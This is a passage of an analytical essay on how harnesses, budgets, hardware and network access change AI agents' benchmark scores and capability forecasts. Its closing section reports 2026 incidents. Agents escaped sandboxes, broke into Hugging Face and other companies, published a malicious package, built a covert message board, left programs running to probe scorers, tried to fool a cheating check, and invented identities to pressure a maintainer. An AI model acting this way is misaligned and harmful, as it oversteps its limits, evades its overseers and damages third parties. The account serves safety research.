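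The success rate rose by 6 points from the strictest setting to the most generous, partly because fewer runs crashed. Infrastructure failures affected 5.8% of tasks at the strictest setting, 2.1% at three times the recommended amount, and 0.5% with no limit. But up to three times the recommended amount, the success rate changed by no more than chance could explain, because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway.

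Above that point, the extra resources let agents solve tasks they couldn't solve before. They could now install large packages, start resource-intensive programs and run test suites that used a lot of memory. Crashes fell by a further 1.6 points while successes rose by almost 4, so fewer crashes would explain less than half of the rise even if every run that no longer crashed had succeeded.

One task involves fitting a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on one another. Some models begin by installing the usual Python data packages. Under a tight memory limit, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch, which needs little memory. The memory limit can therefore affect which of two models looks better at this task.

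On SWE-bench, another coding benchmark, five times the memory raised scores by only 1.54 points. Anthropic could detect such a small effect because it ran 227 problems ten times each. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, reports that across 60,000 runs on a version of the same benchmark, scores based on one run per task differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points with nothing changed. A developer who ran each problem once would probably miss the effect of the extra memory, or see an effect that wasn't there. Anthropic recommends scepticism about differences of less than 3 points between models unless their set-ups are known to match.

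Infrastructure can also limit which tasks a model is tested on. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because of trouble with the environments.

All of this concerns ordinary memory and processors. An agent with a graphics processor can train its own model, as Sonthalia and colleagues' agents could. The gains might then be much larger than a few points, but Anthropic's experiments don't test that.

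### Two harnesses on the same day

Changing the harness can affect scores much more than changing the hardware. The clearest example is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced in March. The agent receives no instructions and has to discover the controls, rules and goal by playing. Its score depends on how many actions it takes compared with people, so blind trial and error lowers the score.

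OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the official ARC-AGI-3 test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to the harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its earlier moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

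OpenAI kept the model's reasoning and summarized material instead of deleting it, a process it calls compaction. On the 25 public games, the model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI had an interest in a better score, but ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, found a similar effect in its own test of OpenAI's next model.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 3 September 2026, gives results for two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes a model selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long histories. The "reasoning effort" setting controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

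| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

ARC Prize compares the best score on each harness, 62.7% and 99.9%, but these scores come from different effort settings. At the same setting, the gap ranges from 36 points at maximum effort to about 80 points at low effort. The effort setting hardly affected scores with the adapter.

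The model did better because it could reuse work it had already done, not because it had a larger token budget. Where both harnesses solved a game at the same effort setting, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens in total and were about 3.7 times as fast.

ARC Prize concludes that the Standard harness shows how models compare when they all have the same minimal interface, while the adapter shows how well a model performs with the memory features its maker designed for it. The foundation now publishes both scores with clear labels. It defines artificial general intelligence as a system able to acquire any human skill as efficiently as a human, and thinks a future system of this kind should succeed with the Standard harness too. It doesn't claim that Astra is such a system, partly because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much of the real world.

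TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Those scores come from different harnesses as well as different models. On the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra, which is still a very large gain.

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a second-hand account of results from December, reports the same pattern in newer models. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with an adapter and 70.3% on the Standard harness, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led on the Standard harness with 81.2%.

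### Whether the gain belongs to the model

TNW objects that the 99.9% score belongs to an assembled system, whereas OpenAI sells a model. The objection has some merit, but the adapter relies on documented features that any OpenAI customer can switch on. OpenAI also says that it trains its models with their earlier reasoning available. On that view, the Standard harness removes something the model was trained to rely on, and 62.7% is the score of an impaired model. The Standard harness also has its own rules about what the model retains, so 62.7% is not the score of a bare model either.

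It helps to ask whether the model or the people who built its harness supplied the knowledge. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet would exclude harnesses that are custom-made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings open to every customer if testers report the settings and the cost.

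An earlier test shows why he draws the line there. The Decoder reported in March 2026 that Anthropic's Opus 4.6, using a hand-crafted harness, scored 97.1% on a game the harness's designers knew, then 0% on an unfamiliar one. Most of the first score evidently came from the designers' work. Other cases are harder for outsiders to classify. TNW reports that Claude Opus 5 cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia, up from 30.2%. How much of that result is due to the model depends on what Nvidia put in the harness.

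Agents can also write the extra software themselves. ARC Prize tested Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which included a sandbox for running code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote programs to navigate, handle combat, predict the guards' patrols and check its predictions against what happened. It had not been given that knowledge of the game. ARC Prize nevertheless treats the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the people who set the human baseline had no code interpreter or scratchpad.

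I don't think a gain can always be divided between model and workspace, even in principle. In Cheng and colleagues' mathematics test, access to the same computer raised DeepSeek's score by 7.9 points and lowered Qwen3-4B's by 13.5, which widened the gap between them from 43.8 points to 65.2. The extra 21.4 points can't be credited to the computer or the better model alone, because they appear only when the two are combined.

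Zhou and colleagues treat the boundary between an agent and its environment as a design choice and evaluate the two as one system. This suits a developer who wants to know what might happen in a particular sandbox, because the outcome depends on both together. If an agent identifies a dangerous molecule with OPSIN's help, it makes little practical difference whether the chemical knowledge came from the agent or from OPSIN.

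Developers sell access to their models, and customers run those models in harnesses the developers have never seen. Scores from one harness may then be a poor guide to performance in another, so developers need to know whether a model can exploit a good workspace in general or only did well with software written for the test.

### When only the environment changes

Earlier test results may no longer apply after a developer changes the sandbox or harness, even if the weights stay the same. At low effort, Astra scored 17.5% with one way of handling its memory and 98.0% with another. If a safety test had used the first and customers the second, the test would have greatly underestimated what the model could do for customers.

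The apparent size of a change is also a poor predictor of its effect. Removing every limit on memory and processors moved Anthropic's score by 6 points. Letting Astra keep text it had already written moved its score by several times as much, without adding a tool, a connection or a processor. A developer who reviews only requests for more hardware or wider access would miss this kind of change.

Additions can also lower performance, as they did for GPT-5's biomedicine score. ARC Prize (2026) found that one prize-winning entry in a contest on the same puzzle games got its best result with all its extra components switched off.

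To find out what caused a gain, a developer has to change one thing at a time. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) does this for agents that improve their own harnesses as they play the 25 public games. These agents also get more computation, which might help by itself, so the paper compares them with a version that can keep refining its answers but has a fixed harness. The self-made changes brought clear benefits. They also complicate record-keeping, because an agent that writes its own memory and tools ends a run with a different workspace from the one the developer approved.

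Testing every combination soon becomes expensive. The twelve results in ARC Prize's table, which cover one model, one benchmark and two harnesses, cost about $359,000 in total. A developer that changes its environments every week can't repeat all its tests at that price, so it has to judge in advance which changes are likely to matter.

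## Whether the gains can be predicted

A developer who can't repeat every test after every change has to rely on forecasts. The second premise of the argument for concern is that these forecasts fail because test results from a smaller workspace can't be used to predict what a system will do in a larger one. Most research on forecasting AI capabilities is about model size. Its results may not apply to workspace size, because enlarging the workspace, unlike enlarging the model, doesn't change the weights.

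### The dispute about abrupt abilities

In 2022, Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which larger language models have and smaller ones lack. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) quotes their conclusion that nobody can predict these abilities "by simply extrapolating the performance improvements on smaller-scale models". On some tasks, models did no better than guessing up to a certain size and then improved steeply. If dangerous skills emerge this way, they can't be predicted by testing small models.

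Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of the jumps might come from the scoring. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, an exact-match test gives no credit for a nearly right answer, so a small improvement in the model can make its score jump. Smoother measures, such as the probability a model assigns to the correct token, rose predictably with model size.

This reply doesn't settle the matter. Du and colleagues, quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), compared models by pre-training loss (how badly a model predicts text) rather than by size. On certain tasks, models stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell below a threshold, and the threshold remained under continuous scores. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adds that people often care about the all-or-nothing result, and that researchers may identify the smooth measure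 only after the jump, which is too late for a forecast.

### The arithmetic of many steps

Steady progress on single steps can produce sudden success on a long task. Suppose a task has 32 steps, as AISI's simulated network attack does, and the first failure ends the attempt. If a model completes each step with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the whole task with probability p³².

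| Reliability per step | Average steps completed | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.0 | 0.08% |
| 90% | 8.7 | 3% |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19% |
| 98% | 23.3 | 52% |
| 99% | 27.2 | 72% |
| 99.9% | 31.5 | 97% |

As reliability rises from 90 to 99 percent, the average number of steps completed triples, while complete successes become about 21 times as common. A tester who counts steps therefore sees the model improving before complete successes jump from almost none.

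Counting the steps in a task gives a warning, but an exact forecast is harder because small errors in the estimated reliability per step compound. If a tester expects 98 percent reliability per step and the model achieves 99, the tester will forecast a 52 percent success rate on a 32-step task when the actual rate is 72 percent. For a 200-step task, the forecast will be 2 percent when the actual rate is 13 percent.

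The same arithmetic shows how long a task a model can manage. It has an even chance of completing n steps when pⁿ = 0.5, so

n = ln 0.5 ÷ ln p

This gives about 7 steps at 90 percent reliability, 69 at 99 percent and 693 at 99.9 percent. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) concludes that accuracy gains that look negligible on short tasks can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can complete.

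The same paper found that real models don't have a constant reliability per step. In *Staying on Task* (2026), the overall accuracy of the leading model, from DeepSeek, fell from 91 percent on tasks of a nominal 4,000 tokens to 55 percent at 128,000. The decline also depended heavily on the kind of work. At the longest setting, the model still scored 96 percent on arithmetic but only 26 percent on rearranging tables.

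Suppose a model completes each of the first 16 steps of a task with 99 percent reliability and each of the last 16 with 95 percent. Its chance of finishing is 37 percent, but a forecast extrapolated from short tasks at 99 percent per step would be 72 percent. If the model notices and repairs its mistakes, the forecast may instead be too low.

### Forecasts for larger models

Since 2025, researchers have become better at predicting how larger models will score. At Apple, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and fitted a simple formula to their benchmark scores:

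−ln(accuracy) = A ÷ Cᵅ

Here C is the amount of computation used in training, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. If α is such that ten times the computation halves the right-hand side, a model that scores 1 percent would reach 10 percent after one tenfold increase, then 32, 56 and 75 percent after the next three. Scores rise slowly at first and steeply in the middle, with no break in the underlying trend.

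Krajewski and colleagues used the formula to predict scores on twelve benchmarks for models with training budgets up to 6.7 times the largest used in the fit. The predictions were wrong by 2.0 percentage points on average, and by 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. However, they excluded scores less than 5 points above chance from the fit, so the method needs models that have already begun to succeed.

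An accurate prediction of average performance can also miss surprises on individual problems. Krajewski and colleagues note that OpenAI predicted GPT-4's average result on a programming test using models trained with as little as a thousandth of the computation. Performance on individual problems did not always improve with scale, even though the average did.

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, tackled the harder case in which small models score close to zero. They made the problems easier by degrees, for example by showing the model part of a worked solution. With enough help, even small models solved some problems, and their scores rose smoothly as the help increased. The researchers then fitted one formula to both model size and amount of help, and used it to predict a large model's score with no help.

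In the most striking test, the target model was trained with 1,000 times as much computation as any model in the fit and scored 25.9 percent on GSM8K. The new method predicted that score to within 3 points, while an ordinary fit to the same small models was off by 13 points. This version of the method needs a stronger model that can see the solution and influences each token the smaller model writes. The simpler versions still need worked solutions, which may not exist for a dangerous task that nobody has completed.

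Van Adrichem and colleagues also leave out of their detailed discussion the model families in which every model scored zero without help, because predicting zero there would be trivial. A developer worried about a dangerous skill wouldn't know in advance whether the next model belonged in that group. Including those cases would make it easier to judge how often the method raises false alarms.

These results weaken the claim that abilities appear without warning as models grow, but they provide much less evidence about workspaces. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* points out that many academic studies of emergence keep the software around the model fixed to isolate the effect of scale. Van Adrichem and colleagues expect hints to help with long agent tasks too, but their experiments cover question-and-answer benchmarks.

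### The elicitation gap

A forecast can also go wrong because it starts from too low an estimate of what a system can already do. The elicitation gap is the difference between the capabilities a system shows in tests and those it shows with better prompts, tools or budgets. Davidson and colleagues described the problem early on in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023).

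Changing only the prompt can reveal a large gap between a model's measured and actual ability. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), requiring brief answers raised the accuracy of Meta's large model Llama-3.1-405B from 41.5 to 67.2 percent. This gain of 26 points is not typical, because the 115 problems were ones on which larger models had done worse than smaller ones. But the model did better when it had to write less, so a tester who looked for hidden ability only by raising the token budget would have missed the gain.

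AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the gain from a larger token budget as a change in time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes 80 percent of the time. On AISI's short cyber tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the best models' estimated horizon from about 2 hours to 14. For one recent model, it rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours.

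The gap also affects estimates of how fast AI is improving. For models released over the previous year, AISI found that the horizon grew about 60 percent faster when measured with the larger budget. If the horizon doubled every six months with the small budget, it would be four times as long after a year. At a growth rate 60 percent higher, it would be about nine times as long. A developer who measured the gap once and added the same allowance to every later model would therefore underestimate the larger-budget horizon by more with each new model.

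The developer also cannot assume that a harness will help the next model as much as it helped the last. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) compares working over many turns with producing a solution in one go. For preview versions of DeepSeek V4, the two approaches gave almost the same results. The final versions had comparable base models but much more training as coding agents, and they did clearly better over many turns than in one go. The paper calls this evidence suggestive. If the pattern is general, a new harness that shows no benefit on an early version of a model may still help the released version.

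A measured gap is always a lower limit, since nobody can try every prompt and tool. For example, someone who had tested Astra only with ARC Prize's standard harness would have had no number from which to predict its score with the adapter. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, the greatest concern is a technique that outsiders discover after release and can use with ordinary access to the model. Many users could then gain a capability that had never been tested for safety.

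However, the gap doesn't include newly acquired capabilities. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) uses "creation" for training that extends what a model can reach, so a gain from extended RL training may not have been part of the gap.

### From a few attempts to many

Repeated attempts are the easiest type of workspace enlargement to study because each attempt is separate. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains that average results across tasks improve much more slowly than results on any single task, because tasks differ in difficulty and the ones still unsolved after many attempts are the hardest.

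The usual shortcut is to plot the results on logarithmic scales and extend a straight line. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, show how this can mislead. Suppose that the share of tasks still unsolved after k attempts is

0.9 ÷ k + 0.1 ÷ k⁰·²

After 10 attempts, 15 percent remain unsolved. A line through the first and tenth attempts predicts that 0.4 percent will remain after 1,000, but the true figure is 2.6 percent, about seven times as high. The prediction is too low because the first term dominates at the start and then fades, leaving the second, which shrinks slowly.

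Kazdan and colleagues instead estimate how difficulty varies across tasks and give most of their attempts to the hardest ones. They checked their forecasts against 10,000 real attempts per problem and found them more accurate than those of earlier methods.

Even a good prediction method can't recover information that the tests didn't collect. Singh and Singh (2026) prove in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* that different mixtures of easy and hard tasks can produce exactly the same pattern of results for a given number of attempts per task, then diverge with more attempts. Making more attempts at each task reduces this ambiguity, but adding tasks doesn't remove it.

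A model might fail all 16 attempts at each of 100 tasks. If its chance of success were 1 in 1,000 on every attempt, this would happen about a fifth of the time. A tester who sees these 1,600 failures could therefore be testing a model that would solve about 63 of the tasks if given 1,000 attempts at each, or a model with no chance of success, which would solve none.

Singh and Singh measured this uncertainty on four sets of results that include 10,000 attempts per task. With only 16 attempts, the possible failure rates at 1,000 attempts differed by a factor of 1.5 in the best case and more than 2,600 in the worst. Failure rates that differ by a factor of 2,600 can still correspond to similar success rates, such as 97.4 and 99.999 percent. With 64 attempts, the range narrowed to about 3 percent on the two sets of competition mathematics and almost to a single value on GSM8K.

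They also tested the kind of forecasting model that Kazdan and colleagues recommend. Its forecasts were somewhat too pessimistic on three of the four sets, but on GSM8K it understated the remaining failures by a factor of at least 85, under one convention for estimating very low success rates. The error came from a single problem that the language model solved 13 times in 10,000, while it solved every other problem more than 20 percent of the time. The forecasting model assumes that difficulty follows a smooth curve, which makes little allowance for one such outlier. The hard task that a safety tester cares about may be an outlier of this kind.

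All of these methods assume that nothing learned in one attempt carries over to another. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude agents that reflect on a failure, repair code after an error message or adapt an attack to the response. Agents do much of this kind of work during a long run.

### Longer runs, and what breaks a curve

For a single long run, a tester can measure how quickly the score is still rising when the budget ends. McFadyen and colleagues divide the gain from the last doubling of the budget by log₁₀ 2 to get the slope per tenfold increase in budget. If a score rises from 60 to 63 percent over the last doubling, the slope is about 10 points. They call a slope below 1 point weak remaining growth.

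The slope at the end of the curve doesn't guarantee what comes next, because a steep curve can flatten soon after the last measurement. AISI found that scores on two software benchmarks rose between 1 million and 10 million tokens. If that rise had continued, SWE-Bench Pro scores would have gained several more points between 16 million and 30 million tokens, but they hardly improved. This is a rough check, since AISI's figure for the rise covers both benchmarks.

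A flat curve is equally ambiguous. Model E's curve was flat in the tests by Seah and colleagues, and doubling its budget did add little. But complete successes on AISI's 32-step attack stayed at zero only until the budget was large enough. Counting completed steps would help tell these cases apart.

Across 289 software and cyber tasks, AISI found that the fewest tokens any agent needed rose with the time a skilled person would take. A tester can use this to estimate whether a budget is large enough for a longer task. The estimate is rough because AISI's fitted exponent of 0.7 to 1.0 means that a task 60 times as long needs at most about 60 times the tokens, but its own illustration has an agent using thousands of tokens for a one-minute task and millions for an hour-long one. AISI lists predicting high-budget results from lower-budget runs as an open question and is developing methods for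 it.

Evidence from research agents is mixed. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) mainly studied whether language models can predict the rest of a model's training from its first 20 percent. On smooth loss curves, the best forecasts had about a third of the error that comes from assuming no further change. On the noisier reward curves of RL, they had more than half of that error, and no method reliably identified failing runs in advance. For agents working on research tasks, forecasts of a single run were no better than assuming the agent would stay at its latest score. Combining several runs of each task gave a fairly good ranking of the tasks by how much improvement was still to come, with a rank correlation of 0.72, where 1 is perfect.

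A fitted curve can fail when an agent changes strategy. The agents described earlier had to label 5.62 million documents with 5 million tokens. If reading and labelling a document takes 100 tokens, an agent that works through them one by one finishes less than 1 percent, and extrapolating from its progress gives a requirement of 562 million tokens. An agent that labels a few thousand documents and trains a small model on them can finish the whole set within the original budget. This result can't be predicted from the first agent's progress, and a somewhat larger budget may make the switch possible.

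A new tool also makes gains hard to predict, because a curve of scores against tokens describes work done without that tool. When Cheng and colleagues gave models a plain computer, most models' mathematics scores rose but one model's fell, so even the direction of the change was uncertain before testing.

A test can't be used to fit a trend once models pass nearly all of its tasks. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 rarely failed even the longest of AISI's short cyber tasks, which take a person up to 12 hours, so AISI could set only a very loose upper limit on their time horizons. Both models had also clearly outperformed the trend from earlier models, and AISI could not yet tell whether they were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. Harder tasks would allow tighter estimates, but the earlier trend would still have failed to predict these two models.

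### Which enlargements are predictable

Gains are easiest to predict when they come from giving the model more independent attempts at tasks it sometimes solves. A developer that has run 64 or more attempts at each task can probably make a useful forecast of the average success rate across tasks at several hundred attempts. For tasks the model has never solved, the developer can estimate an upper limit on the success rate but can't tell whether success is rare or impossible.

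The gain from using more tokens in a single run is less predictable. A developer can say roughly which tasks need a larger budget and whether scores are still rising, but the size of the gain varies widely between models. On FrontierMath, McFadyen and colleagues report a spread nearly as large as the average gain. Forecasting one or two doublings of the token budget ahead seems reasonable if the agent keeps working the same way. A twentyfold increase needs a direct test, and any safety margin based on the forecast should allow for an error as large as the gain.

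Extra memory and processors tend to make a difference when they cross a threshold, as they did in Anthropic's tests. A developer can predict some of these thresholds by checking how much memory the relevant programs need, which is more informative than extrapolating from a trend.

Gains from new tools and harnesses are the hardest to predict, and here the second premise is close to correct. What a developer learns from one model may not hold for the next, and RL with the new tool can change the result again. The developer can still discover these gains by testing the combination before using it widely. Such testing is harder for a live network connection, because what an agent can do with one depends on the websites, services and other agents it connects to.

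## Network connections and contact with other agents

A developer can say exactly how much a larger token budget adds to a workspace, but nobody can do the same for a network connection, because it adds whatever is at the other end, and that changes daily without any action by the developer. In the summer of 2026, agents that got onto the internet found many things that no developer had listed as part of the workspace: software, datasets, storage space, a computing environment that someone had left open, passwords that strangers had exposed on public pages, people to write to, and notes from other agents.

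Network access also exposes other people to an agent's mistakes. In a closed sandbox, a mistake usually spoils one attempt, and deleting the sandbox removes the damage. If an agent publishes a file or logs in to somebody's server, the effects outlast the sandbox, and people who never agreed to take part in a test have to deal with them. Hugging Face detected an intruder in July without knowing who was behind it. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, the company had already contacted law enforcement when it disclosed the attack on 16 July, five days before OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible.

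An agent without direct internet access can still have outside connections through a service it shares with other machines. The service may have its own route to the internet, or it may let one agent leave data for another to find. A list of a sandbox's connections therefore has to include those of every service the sandbox can reach.

### Four incidents in 2026

In three of the four incidents below, the agents had connections that the developer didn't know about. In the AISI tests, the institute had opened the connection on purpose.

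| Incident | Connections the developer intended | Connections the agents had |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July | Package installation through an internal service, with no direct internet access and no contact between agents | A route to the internet through that service, and a place in it to leave messages for one another |
| Anthropic, April to July | A simulated network without internet access | The live internet |
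| AISI, July | The live internet, mainly for downloading tools | The live internet |
| OpenAI, 20 September | A search tool, without open internet access | A route to the internet through a misconfigured DNS server |

OpenAI's July incident began in a test of how well its models could attack software. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) names two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. OpenAI had switched off its usual filters against cyberattacks to measure the most the models could do. In the benchmark, ExploitGym, each agent gets a program with a known weakness and must exploit it to retrieve a hidden piece of text, called the flag.

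Agents reached the public internet on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. They ran commands on 41 of the workers behind its dataset service, copied four private code repositories, and gained the equivalent of administrator access to a cluster of machines. They went from running code on one worker to having administrative access to several clusters in under 13 hours.

The agents stored files in a user's account at another company, which OpenAI doesn't name, and launched part of the attack from a customer's environment at Modal, a cloud computing company. Modal's technology chief, Akshat Bubna, said that the customer had left this environment open to anyone on the internet and that Modal's own isolation was not breached (quoted in Willison, 2026). On 19 July, agents took administrator control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure, which set off the alert that led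 OpenAI to discover their other activity.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises how much OpenAI missed before the breach. Agents had been leaving messages for each other in the package service since May, and on 26 May they used it to get onto the internet. An internal team noticed some of this at about that time. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run that was misusing the service, but the people on call advised that nobody needed to stop it. The agents' traffic brought the service down on 4 July. OpenAI then discovered that agents had gained administrator control of the service. It rebuilt the service, repaired the flaw they had used and erased their messages. Less than two days after the rebuilt service came online, agents used a different flaw to reach the internet again.

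Erasing the messages did not change the models' weights. OpenAI had trained the research model during the weeks when agents could use the service to communicate and get online, and it reports that this training sometimes rewarded improvised communication. OpenAI thinks this probably made the idea of a message board more obvious to the model later. An accidental connection in a training workspace can therefore affect a model's behavior after the developer has closed the connection.

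Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it withdrew the benchmark, removed the package service from that environment and required microVMs there. It also stopped all use of the research model and models derived from it. The stricter rules followed in August.

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs in which Claude could have got online. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude broke into the real systems of three organisations. Claude's prompts described its environment as a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which supplied the environments.

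In four of the six runs, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. It got into a database and extracted credentials. In the fifth run, Mythos 5 published a harmful package in the public Python package index. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of them belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. In the sixth run, a research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

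The false description of the workspace made the problem worse. Early in its run, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the machines showed the year as 2026. A model that knew it was online might have stopped at that point, and Anthropic accepts that a correct prompt could have changed Claude's behaviour.

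Six runs out of 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500. This figure combines the chances of access, an attempt and success from the earlier formula. The rate at which Claude misuses an open connection can't be calculated from it, because Anthropic doesn't say how many of the runs actually had one.

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it began the review. It has since expanded its monitoring of test records and its checks on suppliers. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated summary in its incident monitor, adds that Anthropic temporarily halted some training and made organisational changes. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the break-ins themselves.

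AISI's *Incident Report* covers tests in which agents had to attack a simulated network. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and because a human attacker would have it. It also had the developers' cyber filters switched off. In 122 tests with seven models, AISI found 19 actions outside the task, spread across 10 of the tests. No agent broke out of the sandbox or tried to.

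In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert harmful code into a public software project. It looked up the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused. The agent also sent files and messages to other real people and left instructions where it expected other companies' AI systems to read them. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that in several cases only somebody's vigilance prevented it.

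The activity started on 25 July, and AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. AISI is now adding finer network controls and live monitoring to its cyber tests, and will require a reason before granting internet access each time. It will also check that agents can solve each task in the intended way, because faulty prompts had led some of them to believe they couldn't.

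On 20 September, a month after OpenAI introduced its August rules, an agent looking for a blog post's author got online through the misconfigured server. The incident led OpenAI to pause training and later to adopt the offline environment.

### What contact between agents added

OpenAI did not intend its ExploitGym agents to have any contact with each other. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched sent more than 70,000 messages and files through an improvised message board between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of those agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Two of the investigators work for METR and the third for Redwood Research.

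In the earlier example of a thousand copies that share notes, once one copy had solved the first step, all of them could try the second. Something similar happened here. On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face passwords that their owners had exposed, and posted them on the board. Early the next day, the same agent got one of Hugging Face's servers to disclose internal data. Another agent reproduced the result and posted instructions, and hundreds of others stopped what they were doing to work on the next step. That afternoon, a different agent became the first to run its own commands on Hugging Face's machines.

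The board also let agents get around their individual token caps, because when one ran out, another could continue the project from its notes. The agent that started the board handed its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and far more of its budget left. The newcomer became one of the main organisers. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that originated with it.

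Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own tasks. An agent working alone has little reason to do this, because once its run ends, it can't use what it learned. But other agents on the board could use the results. A few agents left behind programs that reported on the scoring process after they had submitted their answers and shut down. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and urged them to volunteer.

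Wijk and colleagues believe that the group of agents reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Nobody tested this properly, which would have meant giving the same tasks and budgets to an equal number of agents without a board. The investigators couldn't query the research model because OpenAI had restricted access to it.

Other evidence suggests that single agents could do a good deal alone. OpenAI attributes the main chain of break-ins at Hugging Face to one agent, though that agent could draw on what others had posted. It also reports that two agents independently gained control of the virtual machines around their sandboxes. At Anthropic, Claude broke into three organisations without any reported help from other agents, although those organisations had weak defences. Agents probably did not need contact with each other to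 get online or attack an easy target. Contact seems to have mattered more for how far they got into a well-defended company and how many of them took part.

Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90 percent joined in. One agent's discovery changed what hundreds of others did within hours, so a developer who estimates how often a single agent attacks an outside company and multiplies by the number of agents will get the wrong answer for a group like this.

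Working together also caused problems for the agents. They overwrote each other's files and raised false alarms. One announced a risky step and allowed about 40 seconds for objections. They also wasted most of their effort on a shared mistake. Within hours of starting the board, they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and believed that a scoring program would check their records for signs of cheating, so they spent days looking for ways to fool it. OpenAI used no such check, and the agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags.

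Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how this scoring worked, while OpenAI's report describes agents looking for solutions online. The explanations overlap, since the agents searched for private datasets that might have contained both solutions and details of the scoring. The difference matters because removing published answers from the internet would not stop agents that are looking for information about the scorer.

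The investigation has unusual weaknesses. The three investigators had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 records of agents' runs, many of them millions of tokens long, so they had to delegate most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They caught it making errors and could not rule out that it had misled them. At least 7 percent of the records contained command results that agents had faked, although every case the investigators found was a small and obvious test. The message counts come from a copy of the board and are probably more reliable than the accounts of why particular agents acted as they did.

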